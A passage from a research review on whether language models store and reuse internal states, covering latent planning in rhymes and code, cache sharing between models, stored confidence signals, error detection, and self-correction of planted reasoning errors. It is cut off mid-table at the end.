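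Stored states can raise the model's score without any self-monitoring. The states at the memento "x = 11" might retain the −6 from the first line of the algebra or the model's uncertainty about a sign, and either could help. The restart removes both, so we can't tell from the drop in score which one mattered. The probes tested only for a passcode, which is a fact about the text. To show self-monitoring, an experiment would have to remove information about the model's uncertainty, leave the intermediate results in place, and find that the model did worse.

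### Reasoning that restarts from text

Several other methods discard the states altogether. In *InftyThink* (2025), a model reasons for a while, writes a summary and starts again with only the problem and that summary, repeating this until it reaches an answer. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) resets the context after a fixed number of tokens, for example 8,000, and carries over a short piece of the previous text, such as the last few lines. Copying text avoids the risk of summarising mistakes, but *InftyThink+* (2026) argues that summaries better preserve facts from much earlier in the reasoning.

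A good summary may leave out little that a reader would notice. *Accordion-Thinking* (2026) trains models to summarise each step, and two people who checked 20 summaries found only one that missed critical information. The sample is tiny, and details that look unimportant to a person could still help the model.

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues write in their blog post *Memento* that restarting from text would have been much easier for them, because keeping the states required modifying the software that runs the models. They argue that the 15-point drop sets their method apart from those that restart. But the model in their restart condition was never trained to restart, whereas the other methods train for it, so the 50.8% is a poor estimate of what reasoning from text summaries can achieve.

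### Passing states from one model to another

If text leaves out useful parts of a model's internal state, two models might work together better by exchanging states than by exchanging messages. Fu and colleagues tested this with pairs of small models. Both models read the question. A network trained for the purpose then translated the first model's KV cache into a form the second could use and added it to the second model's own cache. For comparison, the first model instead wrote an analysis of the question, which the second read before answering.

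Across four benchmarks, passing the cache beat passing text by an average of 5.4, 4.2 or 3.1 percentage points, depending on which of three models supplied the cache. It was also faster, because the supplying model didn't have to write anything. A further comparison makes this advantage weaker evidence that writing loses information than it first seems. In all the results below, Qwen3-0.6B is the model that answers.

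| What the answering model received | MMLU-Redux | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | C-Eval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 35.5 | 39.2 | 41.0 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Question only, after fine-tuning | 36.8 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 41.5 |
| Written analysis from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.0 | 44.0 | 49.5 | 35.9 | 42.6 |
| Cache from a copy of itself | 42.2 | 50.6 | 52.5 | 40.3 | 46.4 |
| Cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.9 | 52.6 | 54.5 | 41.8 | 48.0 |

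A copy of the same model computes the same states from the same question, so its cache adds no new information. Using that cache still produced 9.5 of the 11 points gained. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the added network, which has roughly half a billion parameters and its own training. At most 1.5 points depend on the second model representing the question differently.

Later methods avoid the trained network. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) takes a weighted average of the caches of two Qwen3 models of different sizes. It found that the combination could outperform both models, although the method works only if their caches have the same dimensions. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) points out that copies of one model can exchange caches directly. LatentMAS does this without extra training, and according to *KVMARK* (2026), it is consistently more accurate on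 mathematics, commonsense and programming tasks than systems that exchange text. But the models in LatentMAS also reason in hidden states before they pass the cache on, so the exchange alone may not explain the gain.

Models can also pass each other hidden states or token embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a network first uses to represent each token. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of methods for passing information between models, separates these from methods that send caches. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes one method that copies the first model's state at its final token into the second model. Another method sends a weighted average of the embeddings of many possible tokens instead of choosing one. This average could preserve a near tie between two tokens, which a single written token would hide.

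Passing a cache between two copies of the same model resembles retaining states in MEMENTO, because the receiver could compute the same cache from the sender's full text, except for any reasoning the sender never wrote down.

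## Planning ahead without writing the plan down

In the MEMENTO experiment, stored states kept information from working that the software had deleted. A state can also hold something the model has not written yet, such as the last word of a line of verse. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found such plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, and reported them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

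The researchers gave Claude the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of this line without planning the ending and chosen a rhyme only at the last word, which is what the researchers expected to find.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Claude's activations are hard to read directly, so the researchers trained a second network to approximate part of its processing with 30 million features, each of which tends to represent one recognisable concept. Working backwards from "rabbit", they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated both.

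Because the second network is only an approximation, they then tested the idea on Claude itself. In one set of tests, they kept Claude's second line unchanged up to the last word and altered the internal state at a single earlier token, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". This changed the probability of the last word only when the altered token was the line break.

The researchers also let Claude rewrite the whole line. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude described the hunger as "a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme had changed too. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added either "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. In a couplet about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "a lone white rabbit".

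The visible text at the planning site is only a line break, and in the first set of tests the rest of the text also stayed the same. The altered plan could therefore affect the last word only through the keys and values stored at the line break, which makes this a clear case of reusing stored states. A fresh copy of Claude could rebuild the plan from the text, so storing it only saves computation, much as Shiller expected of a well-trained model.

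The tests measured which word Claude chose, not whether planning improved its couplets. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not have planned ahead in the other poems, or the second network may have lacked features for the words Claude planned.

### Preparing for later tokens or leaving a trail

A year earlier, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, had set out two possible explanations for why a network would compute "rabbit" several tokens before writing it. The network may be pre-caching, which means computing something because it will be useful for later tokens, even if it doesn't help predict the next one. Or it may be leaving breadcrumbs, which means computing only what it needs for the next token, with the same information happening to be useful later.

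In the algebra example, the model has just written "3x − 2x = 5 + 6" and the next token is a line break. Working out 11 at this point would be pre-caching, since it doesn't help the model predict the line break. Recognising that the text is a worked solution for x would be a breadcrumb, because it helps with both the line break and the rest of the solution.

To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues looked at what training rewards. Let θ_i stand for the network's weights as it uses them at token i, and ℓ_j for its error in predicting what follows token j. That error depends on the weights at every token up to j, because token j reads the earlier states. The training signal for the weights at token i is therefore

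$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell \;=\; \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i \;+\; \sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The term before the plus sign rewards whatever helps at token i, and the sum rewards whatever helps at later tokens. Only the sum can train a network to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues trained some models without the sum, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier states, but it has not been trained to prepare them for later use. If it does much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must be valuable.

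The first experiment used a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer network had to output either the current number or a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, but it can compute each sine as its number arrives and store it for later. When the network needed the sum 30% of the time, ordinary training brought its error down to 0.003. The myopic version had an error of 1.03, not far below the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero.

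On ordinary text, the gap was small. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading them. For a model of this size, breadcrumbs explain nearly all of that benefit. In the Pythia family of models, the gap grew with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the training sequences were only 64 tokens long, which left few later tokens to prepare for.

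The rhyming result looks more like pre-caching, since a line that opens with "His" could end with almost any word. But the two explanations differ on why training produced the computation, and Lindsey and colleagues had no myopically trained Claude for comparison, so their result doesn't settle which is correct.

### How widespread planning is

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) complained that the evidence from Claude consisted of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders could not reproduce it. They used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model by shifting its internal state at a single token, along the difference between its average states for lines ending in one sound and lines ending in another. Before steering, a Gemma 2 model followed "a bird's wing" with "where true joy will sing". After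 steering, it wrote "bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

A changed rhyme does not by itself show that the model planned ahead, though. Steering at the last word of the first line may only alter the model's record of how that line sounded, which the model could then look up when it reaches the end of the second line. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore count a representation as planning only if it both causes the later word and shapes the words that lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", but this fails the second condition because the representation is not why the model writes "is".

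By this standard, Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters showed little planning of rhymes. Near the end of the second line, the larger models mostly used the lookup, attending back to the end of the first line to retrieve its sound. Steering changed the rhyme and some of the words before it, but those words did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

Maar and colleagues did find that the earlier words in the second line made the rhyme more likely. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the models to complete what remained. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen had left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, which may have hidden a modest effect of the earlier words.

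Hanna and Ameisen's evidence is stronger for plans that reach only a word or two ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right and had features for "accountant" active before it wrote the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases they had got wrong. Boosting random features did not help. Some smaller models could work out how many dogs were left in a sum but did not use the answer in time to choose the right verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

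Part of the reason may be that pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model continues from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output creates more pressure, because the model must continue from its own poor choices. On this account, the training on checkable answers that Shiller discusses rewards planning rather than self-monitoring.

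### Plans in code and mathematics

Code offers a better test of whether plans are useful, because a program either passes its tests or fails. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) examined 60 simple programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B could solve. They counted a feature as part of a plan if it promoted a later token, and if suppressing it early changed the next token, removed the later one and changed something between them. The model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. The other 36 were inconclusive.

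In one task, the model had to compute the n-th tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. As the model wrote the first bracket, features for the "2" in (n + 2) were already active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model abandoned the formula and wrote a recursive function that failed the tests. In another task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma because it planned to specify the sorting rule next. When the researchers suppressed this plan, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed too.

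Plans can also be wrong. The base version of the model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 tasks in which the tuned version improvised but only 7 of the 13 in which the tuned version planned. On the tetrahedral numbers, the base model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature made it produce the correct formula. This is a rare case in which altering a plan improved the result, but the researchers chose which plan to remove knowing the correct answer, which the model was not given.

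Nainani and colleagues also tried the carrot couplet. Gemma 2 2B ended its line on "a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the model rhymed without planning ahead. Maar and colleagues, however, call implicit planning universal in models down to 1 billion parameters. The findings may differ partly because Maar and colleagues looked for a planned sound, while Nainani and colleagues looked for a planned word. A single couplet is also weak evidence either way.

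In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models plan only a short way ahead during longer reasoning. They trained probes on Qwen3-32B and on a smaller model that they had trained specifically for the study's 12 tasks, which ranged from counting digits to competition mathematics. They trained each probe to predict the final answer, the next few tokens or the length of the whole reasoning trace from the model's state at one token of that trace.

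In one task, the models determine whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times by counting through the digits in writing. After the second-last digit, the probe predicted the smaller model's final answer with 51% accuracy, no better than chance. After the last digit, its accuracy was 97%. The figures for Qwen3-32B were 51% and 94%. On general-knowledge questions, early states contained some information about the answer, but on almost every task, predictions from early states were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Predictions of upcoming tokens also got worse the further ahead the tokens were. Early states were poor predictors of a trace's length, except in tasks where the length of the question indicates it.

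However, a model could encode a plan to expand the brackets and then collect the terms without encoding the answer, x = 11. The plan might also be spread over several tokens, in which case a probe that reads one state at a time would miss it. The results from the probes for later tokens and for length make a detailed plan less likely, but they do not rule out a rough one.

How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a network stored information about tokens much further ahead. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that when models generated random samples, planning weakened quickly with distance but strengthened as the model's own output built up in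 the context. Eventually the internal states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in future tokens for a Llama model, and close to all of it for a Qwen model. Some of what looks like a stored plan may therefore come from the model reading its own text and continuing the pattern.

### Intermediate steps that never reach the page

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which offers a general way to look for unwritten steps. For every token in the vocabulary, the method finds a direction in the model's internal state that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later. To do this, the researchers averaged the effect of small changes over a thousand prompts:

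$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here h is the residual stream, and the fraction measures how much a small change at layer ℓ and token t changes the final layer's state at the same token or a later one. Multiplying a state by this average and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model output. The averaging picks out concepts that the model could put into words in many situations, rather than states that happen to produce a word in one. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens because such a table of derivatives is called a Jacobian.

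One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state, with the rest left unchanged, changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unwritten step, this kind of swap produced the answer matching the new step 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

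The direction for "spider" might partly encode "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the results. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has. When the model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down the two intermediate steps, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 rising to the top in that order, from earlier to later layers.

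They also removed the ten strongest of these directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Accuracy on the questions with an unwritten step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when they did this over the widest band of layers. Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements hardly fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model with these directions removed did much better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers think this is because the written steps replace the internal ones.

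This suggests that when a model continues a solution, unwritten concepts affect its output most where the text doesn't yet contain the information it needs. Until "x = 11" is written, the model may depend on an internal value, and changing that value can change what it writes next.

These experiments are weaker evidence for storage than the 2025 carrot experiment, in which Lindsey and colleagues altered only the line break. The swaps here covered every token position, so they don't show whether the model retrieved "spider" from an earlier token or worked it out at the last one. The same limitation applies to a couplet in which the researchers replaced a planned "fight" with "light" and Claude changed "the coming fight" to "morning light".

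### Using a plan without knowing about it

A model can use an internal process without being able to describe it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, one part of the network computed an approximate total, near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When they asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition this way, and Claude presumably learned the explanation from them.

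When Claude plans to end a line on "rabbit", its state at the line break seems to contain "rabbit" but not "I am going to end on rabbit". The feature that made Claude end a line on "green" is also active wherever that word appears in ordinary text, and Hanna and Ameisen noticed the same about their features for planned words. The word alone is enough for the model to write towards the rhyme.

The Jacobian lens gives some evidence of a link between unwritten concepts and what models report. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced that concept with "rugby", the model's answer changed to rugby. In tests with other categories, the swapped-in item was among the model's five most probable answers 88% of the time. The same paper found that training a model on what it would say if interrupted changed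 how it behaved without interruption.

So the directions that carry unwritten reasoning also influence the model's reports, which did not happen with the addition. But the swap may have produced the word "rugby" directly, and Lindsey's conditions for introspection exclude reports produced that way. A harder test is whether a model can compare a word on the page with what it earlier intended to write.

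The lens also showed "halfway" and "done" while Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, although neither word was in the prompt or the output. A representation of progress could be very useful in the middle of a solution. But these words may just reflect how far the count had gone, which anyone reading "one, two, three" could infer.

### Choosing the next approach

None of these studies shows a model consulting a stored plan to decide which approach to try next. The nearest case is a small game in the Anthropic paper. Sonnet 4.5 saw a series of its past choices between A and B, ending in A, and read that the latest result had made it either happy or sad. It then had to repeat its last choice or switch. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one. When the researchers swapped the directions for these words between the two prompts, the model's choice flipped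 in both cases.

An unwritten strategy therefore guided the next action. But the prompt named both strategies and stated whether the last result was good, so the model could form its strategy by reading the prompt. It did not have to notice for itself that an earlier plan was failing, and the task included no problem that it could solve well or badly.

In other studies, researchers changed a model's approach by altering its internal states. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) added directions that make a reasoning model outline a plan, try a hypothesis or go back to correct a mistake. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) found that the strategy a model is following can be identified from its internal states. The researchers also trained an added component that let them transfer a strategy from one problem to another. *Chain-of-Thought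 Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took a direction from the model's states during a written solution and used it to rotate a single state when the model answered the same question directly. The model then reasoned with far fewer tokens. All three studies show that internal states can influence how a solution continues, but in each case the researchers supplied the change.

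Xu and colleagues came closer to letting a model's own state determine the decision. Their software used a probe to read the states of the first five tokens, and if these already pointed firmly to one answer, it told Qwen3-32B to skip the reasoning. The model skipped reasoning on 16% of questions in a common-sense test and 12% in a general-knowledge test, and average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. The states evidently held information useful for choosing an approach, but the software read it through the probe and made the choice for the model.

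## Confidence stored when an answer is given

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a probe measured how settled the model's answer was, and software acted on the measurement. A model could do without the probe and the software if it assessed its own answers and acted on the result. Models readily state how sure they are when asked, as a number or in words such as "highly likely". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigates where these ratings come from.

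The study compared two hypotheses about when a model works out its confidence in an answer. One is that it does so only when it reads the request for a rating, by looking back at the question and the answer. The other is that it assesses the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result and retrieves it if a request follows. If the second hypothesis is right, the state at the line break after "x = 11" in the algebra example contains an estimate of whether 11 is right before anyone asks for a rating.

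They also asked what a confidence rating measures. It may simply reflect how probable the answer's tokens were. Research on human and animal decisions calls this a first-order account, in which the signal that produces a choice also determines the confidence in it. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the choice that draws on partly different information. Such an evaluation would be more useful for catching mistakes, because it can favour a different answer from the one the model has just given.

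### Tracing a rating through the network

The main experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Gemma first answered each question in a few words. The researchers then gave it a new prompt containing the question and answer, then a line break, then a list of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally a colon, after which Gemma gave its rating. Because attention only covers earlier text and the prompt doesn't mention confidence until after the line break, any assessment of the answer in Gemma's state at the line break can't be a response to the request for a rating.

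They first tried steering with the average difference between Gemma's states for its most and least confident correct answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised the later rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35, as expected if the assessment forms at the line break and moves to the colon later. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break, which served as a control, or at the token just before the answer, whose state produces the answer's first word.

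Next, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages taken from other answers, so that Gemma no longer had access to the answer. Its confidence ratings fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original state at the line break alone, at layer 25, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none. When they left the answer intact and replaced only the line break's state with an average, the ratings were partly disrupted.

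To test whether these results only mean that the line break stores a copy of the answer, which the network evaluates later, the researchers moved line-break states between questions. When a question that Gemma had answered confidently received the state from one it had been unsure about, Gemma's confidence rating fell, even though the original question and answer were still in the text. The reverse swap raised the rating. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, so the state must carry information about confidence that still affects the rating when moved to another question.

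Finally, they stopped particular tokens from attending to others, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked route | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon reading the control token | about 10% | – |
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% | – |
| Final colon reading the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

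The final colon evidently doesn't evaluate the answer from scratch, but other tokens may do some of the evaluation after the request. In the longer prompt, stopping every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of ratings. When only the line break could read it, 40% changed, so in many cases the instruction tokens must also have taken information directly from the answer. Kumaran and colleagues consider retrieval from storage the dominant mechanism but not the only one. The experiments clearly show that Gemma stores an assessment before the request and uses it, but they are less clear about how much the final rating depends on it.

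### What the stored signal contains

Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together accounted for only 10% of the variation in Gemma's confidence ratings. The state at the line break accounted for a further 38%. This result and the failure of steering just before the answer both favour a second-order account.

The additional information did not make the ratings more accurate. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher token probability 75% of the time and the higher rating from Gemma 71% of the time. A second-order evaluation also need not be self-monitoring. Someone marking a stranger's quiz judges whether each answer fits its question, but that is a judgement about hares' nests or capital cities, not about the person marking.

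The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, although steering had a weaker effect on it. Gemma's results also held, to varying degrees, on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers then tested Magistral Small, Mistral AI's 24-billion-parameter model, which reasons in writing before it answers. Restoring or swapping the state at the line break affected its confidence ratings too, but replacing that state with an average did not make them worse. This may be because the model could get information about confidence from its reasoning trace instead. Probes suggested that this information built up over the trace, and that the trace's last token held about as much of it as the line break did. Magistral also gave the top confidence rating about 92% of the time, which left few less confident answers to study.

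### An assessment made by reading

In all these tests, the model read its answer in the prompt instead of generating it, so the stored assessment also came from reading. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because Gemma would have computed the same state if it had written the same answer after the same text.

That is enough to answer their question of whether the assessment exists before the request. But the equivalence requires all the earlier text to match, and it differed slightly from the text Gemma had when it first answered. At that point, the instructions about confidence came before the question. The ratings Gemma gave then correlated at 0.63 with those it gave later, so the two prompts led to similar but not identical assessments.

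The design cannot show whether having written an answer helps a model judge it, because every answer in the main experiments was Gemma's own. If Gemma stores the same kind of assessment after reading an answer it did not write, having written the answer does not help. A fresh copy of Gemma rebuilds the same states from the same text, so Gemma could have an advantage only over a different model.

Comparisons between models have found little advantage of this kind, including those between Qwen and Llama in *Generalized Correctness Models*. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly. It was 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether Llama 3 70B's answers were correct than Llama's own confidence was, although it had the benefit of that training.

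Such averages may hide a small advantage, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict from one model's internal states whether that model or another would answer correctly. Over all questions, a model's own states generally predicted its correctness no better than the best of the other models' states. When one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics. The probes read the states at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, so even the factual advantage comes from sharing weights with the model that answers, not from having written the answer.

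### Detecting and correcting errors

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) followed up by testing whether the state at the same line break helps a model catch mistakes. They showed Gemma its answers to 7,227 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for the answer again. Gemma called 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

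The stored signal may have little to do with this gain. The first prompt forbade reasoning, but the second answers often included reasoning. The experiment also lacked a condition in which Gemma answered again without checking. Gemma's first answer was in the second prompt, so the improvement could have come from re-reading it.

The evidence about what the state contains is stronger. At the line break, before Gemma had read the request to check its answer, a probe could already predict its verdict. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.96 at predicting which of its own wrong answers Gemma would reject. Stated confidence and token probabilities together scored 0.72, and token probabilities alone were close to guessing. However, the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, and Gemma missed two thirds of its errors.

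The researchers also looked at 856 wrong answers that Gemma later changed, about a third of them to a right answer. Gemma's outward signals, such as its stated confidence, did not predict which changes would succeed (0.48), and the probe predicted this only weakly (0.61). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the state encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its mistake, but a score of 0.61 means that a simple probe can read little of this information from the state.

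To test whether Gemma uses the stored verdict, the researchers again removed the content of the answer, which left Gemma almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the line break's state at layer 30 recovered about 74% of this ability. Removing only that state didn't reduce the ability, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much the same signal. At some layers, removing both reduced it more than removing the last token alone. So Gemma can use the stored verdict to judge its answer. The researchers didn't test whether removing the verdict made the second answers worse.

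They argue that a purely first-order system could not detect any of its own errors, because it always picks the answer it considers most probable. This is too strong for open questions, where the most probable of many answers may still have only a 30% chance of being right. A first-order system could reject such an answer as probably wrong, though it would have no better one to offer.

A further experiment comes closer to testing the effect of authorship. On 1,929 questions, Gemma also judged wrong answers written by GPT-4o, which the prompt attributed to a "candidate". It approved 31% of the most plausible ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers. The gap may not reflect a bias towards its own work, because GPT-4o's wrong answers covered every question, including the many that Gemma had got right, where wrong answers are much easier for it to reject. A fair test would compare Gemma's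 errors with equally plausible errors by someone else on the same questions.

### Passing a question on

A model may store an assessment and report it when asked without otherwise acting on it. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) borrowed a method from animal research, in which an animal shows its confidence by choosing whether to take or skip a test. In the simplest version, the Pass Game, a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and may pass. Ackerman relied mainly on the Delegate Game, in which the model may hand the question to a teammate. The model first sees how the teammate did on 50 other questions, and its goal is to maximize the team's right answers.

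The model decides before it has written an answer, so it has no draft to re-read. It can still judge difficulty from the question, since a question about an obscure point of chemistry looks hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty. For some models, the controls included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Choices followed that estimate more closely in the Pass Game than in the Delegate Game, which is one reason Ackerman preferred the Delegate Game.

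Even with these controls, many models were more likely to delegate questions that they had got wrong in an earlier test. The correlation was weak, at most 0.3, but reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman replaced past correctness with a direct measure of uncertainty, based on how evenly a model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers. Visible signs of difficulty often influenced delegation just as much, and nearly 30% of the signs that did so affected it in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the questions that called for a number, although they did better on these than on average.

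A model gains from knowing its limits only if its team does better than the stronger member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Most teams scored well below their stronger member. Some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, so reluctance to give up questions may have hidden some of their ability to detect their limits. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones tended to track their uncertainty better, so current models may do better still.

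A model can also delegate without representing that it is unsure. If no answer is very probable, delegating may be the most probable option for that reason alone. Ackerman checked this with a version of the task in which the model chose only whether to answer, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The models he tested generally still tracked their uncertainty, but less closely.

In another game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and has to give a different one, but the prompt doesn't include the earlier answer. Ackerman compared this with a neutral prompt that described the answer as lost. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Ackerman ruled out that they were choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic. They seem to have predicted what they would answer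 and then avoided it. This resembles predicting the third letter of one's own reply, as in the experiment by Binder and colleagues, and doesn't require access to any earlier state.

### Whether confidence drives the choice

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to establish that a model's confidence affects its behavior. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured the probability each model assigned to its choice. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, for declining to answer, and urged the models to be careful. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it declined than their difficulty or wording. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

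GPT-4o got 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer right, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. But its right answers fell from 637 to 300, and its wrong ones from 363 to 134. Declining was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B, which declined 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in probability from the fifth option, declining, to the real answers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steering direction may represent readiness to answer as much as confidence. The researchers found this direction by contrasting cases where an answer was much more probable than declining with cases where it was only slightly more probable.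 And because Gemma picks its most probable option, a shift in probability away from declining is nearly the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain.

Another of their results is harder to explain by the probabilities of the options alone. In a separate run, each model read its own answer and rated its confidence in it. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, but in all four models, adding them to the probabilities improved predictions of which questions the model would decline. Kumaran and colleagues consider this consistent with a second-order evaluation but not proof of one. They also found no sign that Gemma had privileged access to whether it was right. After they accounted for both measures of confidence, any further information about correctness in Gemma's state just before the answer did not help predict when it would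 decline.

The models could also adjust how they used their confidence. When the prompt told them to decline to answer if their confidence was below a stated level, they declined more often as that level rose, although Gemma did so reliably only after the researchers reworded the instruction. GPT-4o's own confidence affected its decisions almost twice as much as the level in the prompt did.

All of these decisions were about single short answers. In the follow-up on error detection, Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use the same signal partway through a solution to decide when to backtrack, but they did not test this.

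## Correcting errors planted in the model's own reasoning

To study whether models catch mistakes halfway through a solution, researchers have to know where the mistake is, so many of them plant one. They let a model start solving a problem, change a number or a step in what it wrote, and have it continue from the changed text, which is a form of prefilling.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* gives an example in which Llama 3.3 70B had to calculate Eliza's pay for a 45-hour week. She earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime, so the correct answer is 400 + 5 × 12 = $460. After Llama began its solution, another model changed the overtime multiplier in it to 1.5. When Llama continued, it wrote that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2, not 1.5, and corrected the overtime rate to $12. It could instead have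 followed the error and arrived at $475, or arrived at $460 without mentioning the error.

The model can find this error just by comparing the two numbers, because the problem is still in the context. It has no memory of its original wording, and a fresh copy given the altered text would be in the same state.

### How often models recover

The same study planted errors in the first 100 tokens of solutions by seven models. In another condition, the models continued a faulty opening written by a different model. For five of the seven models, the table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each solved.

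| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
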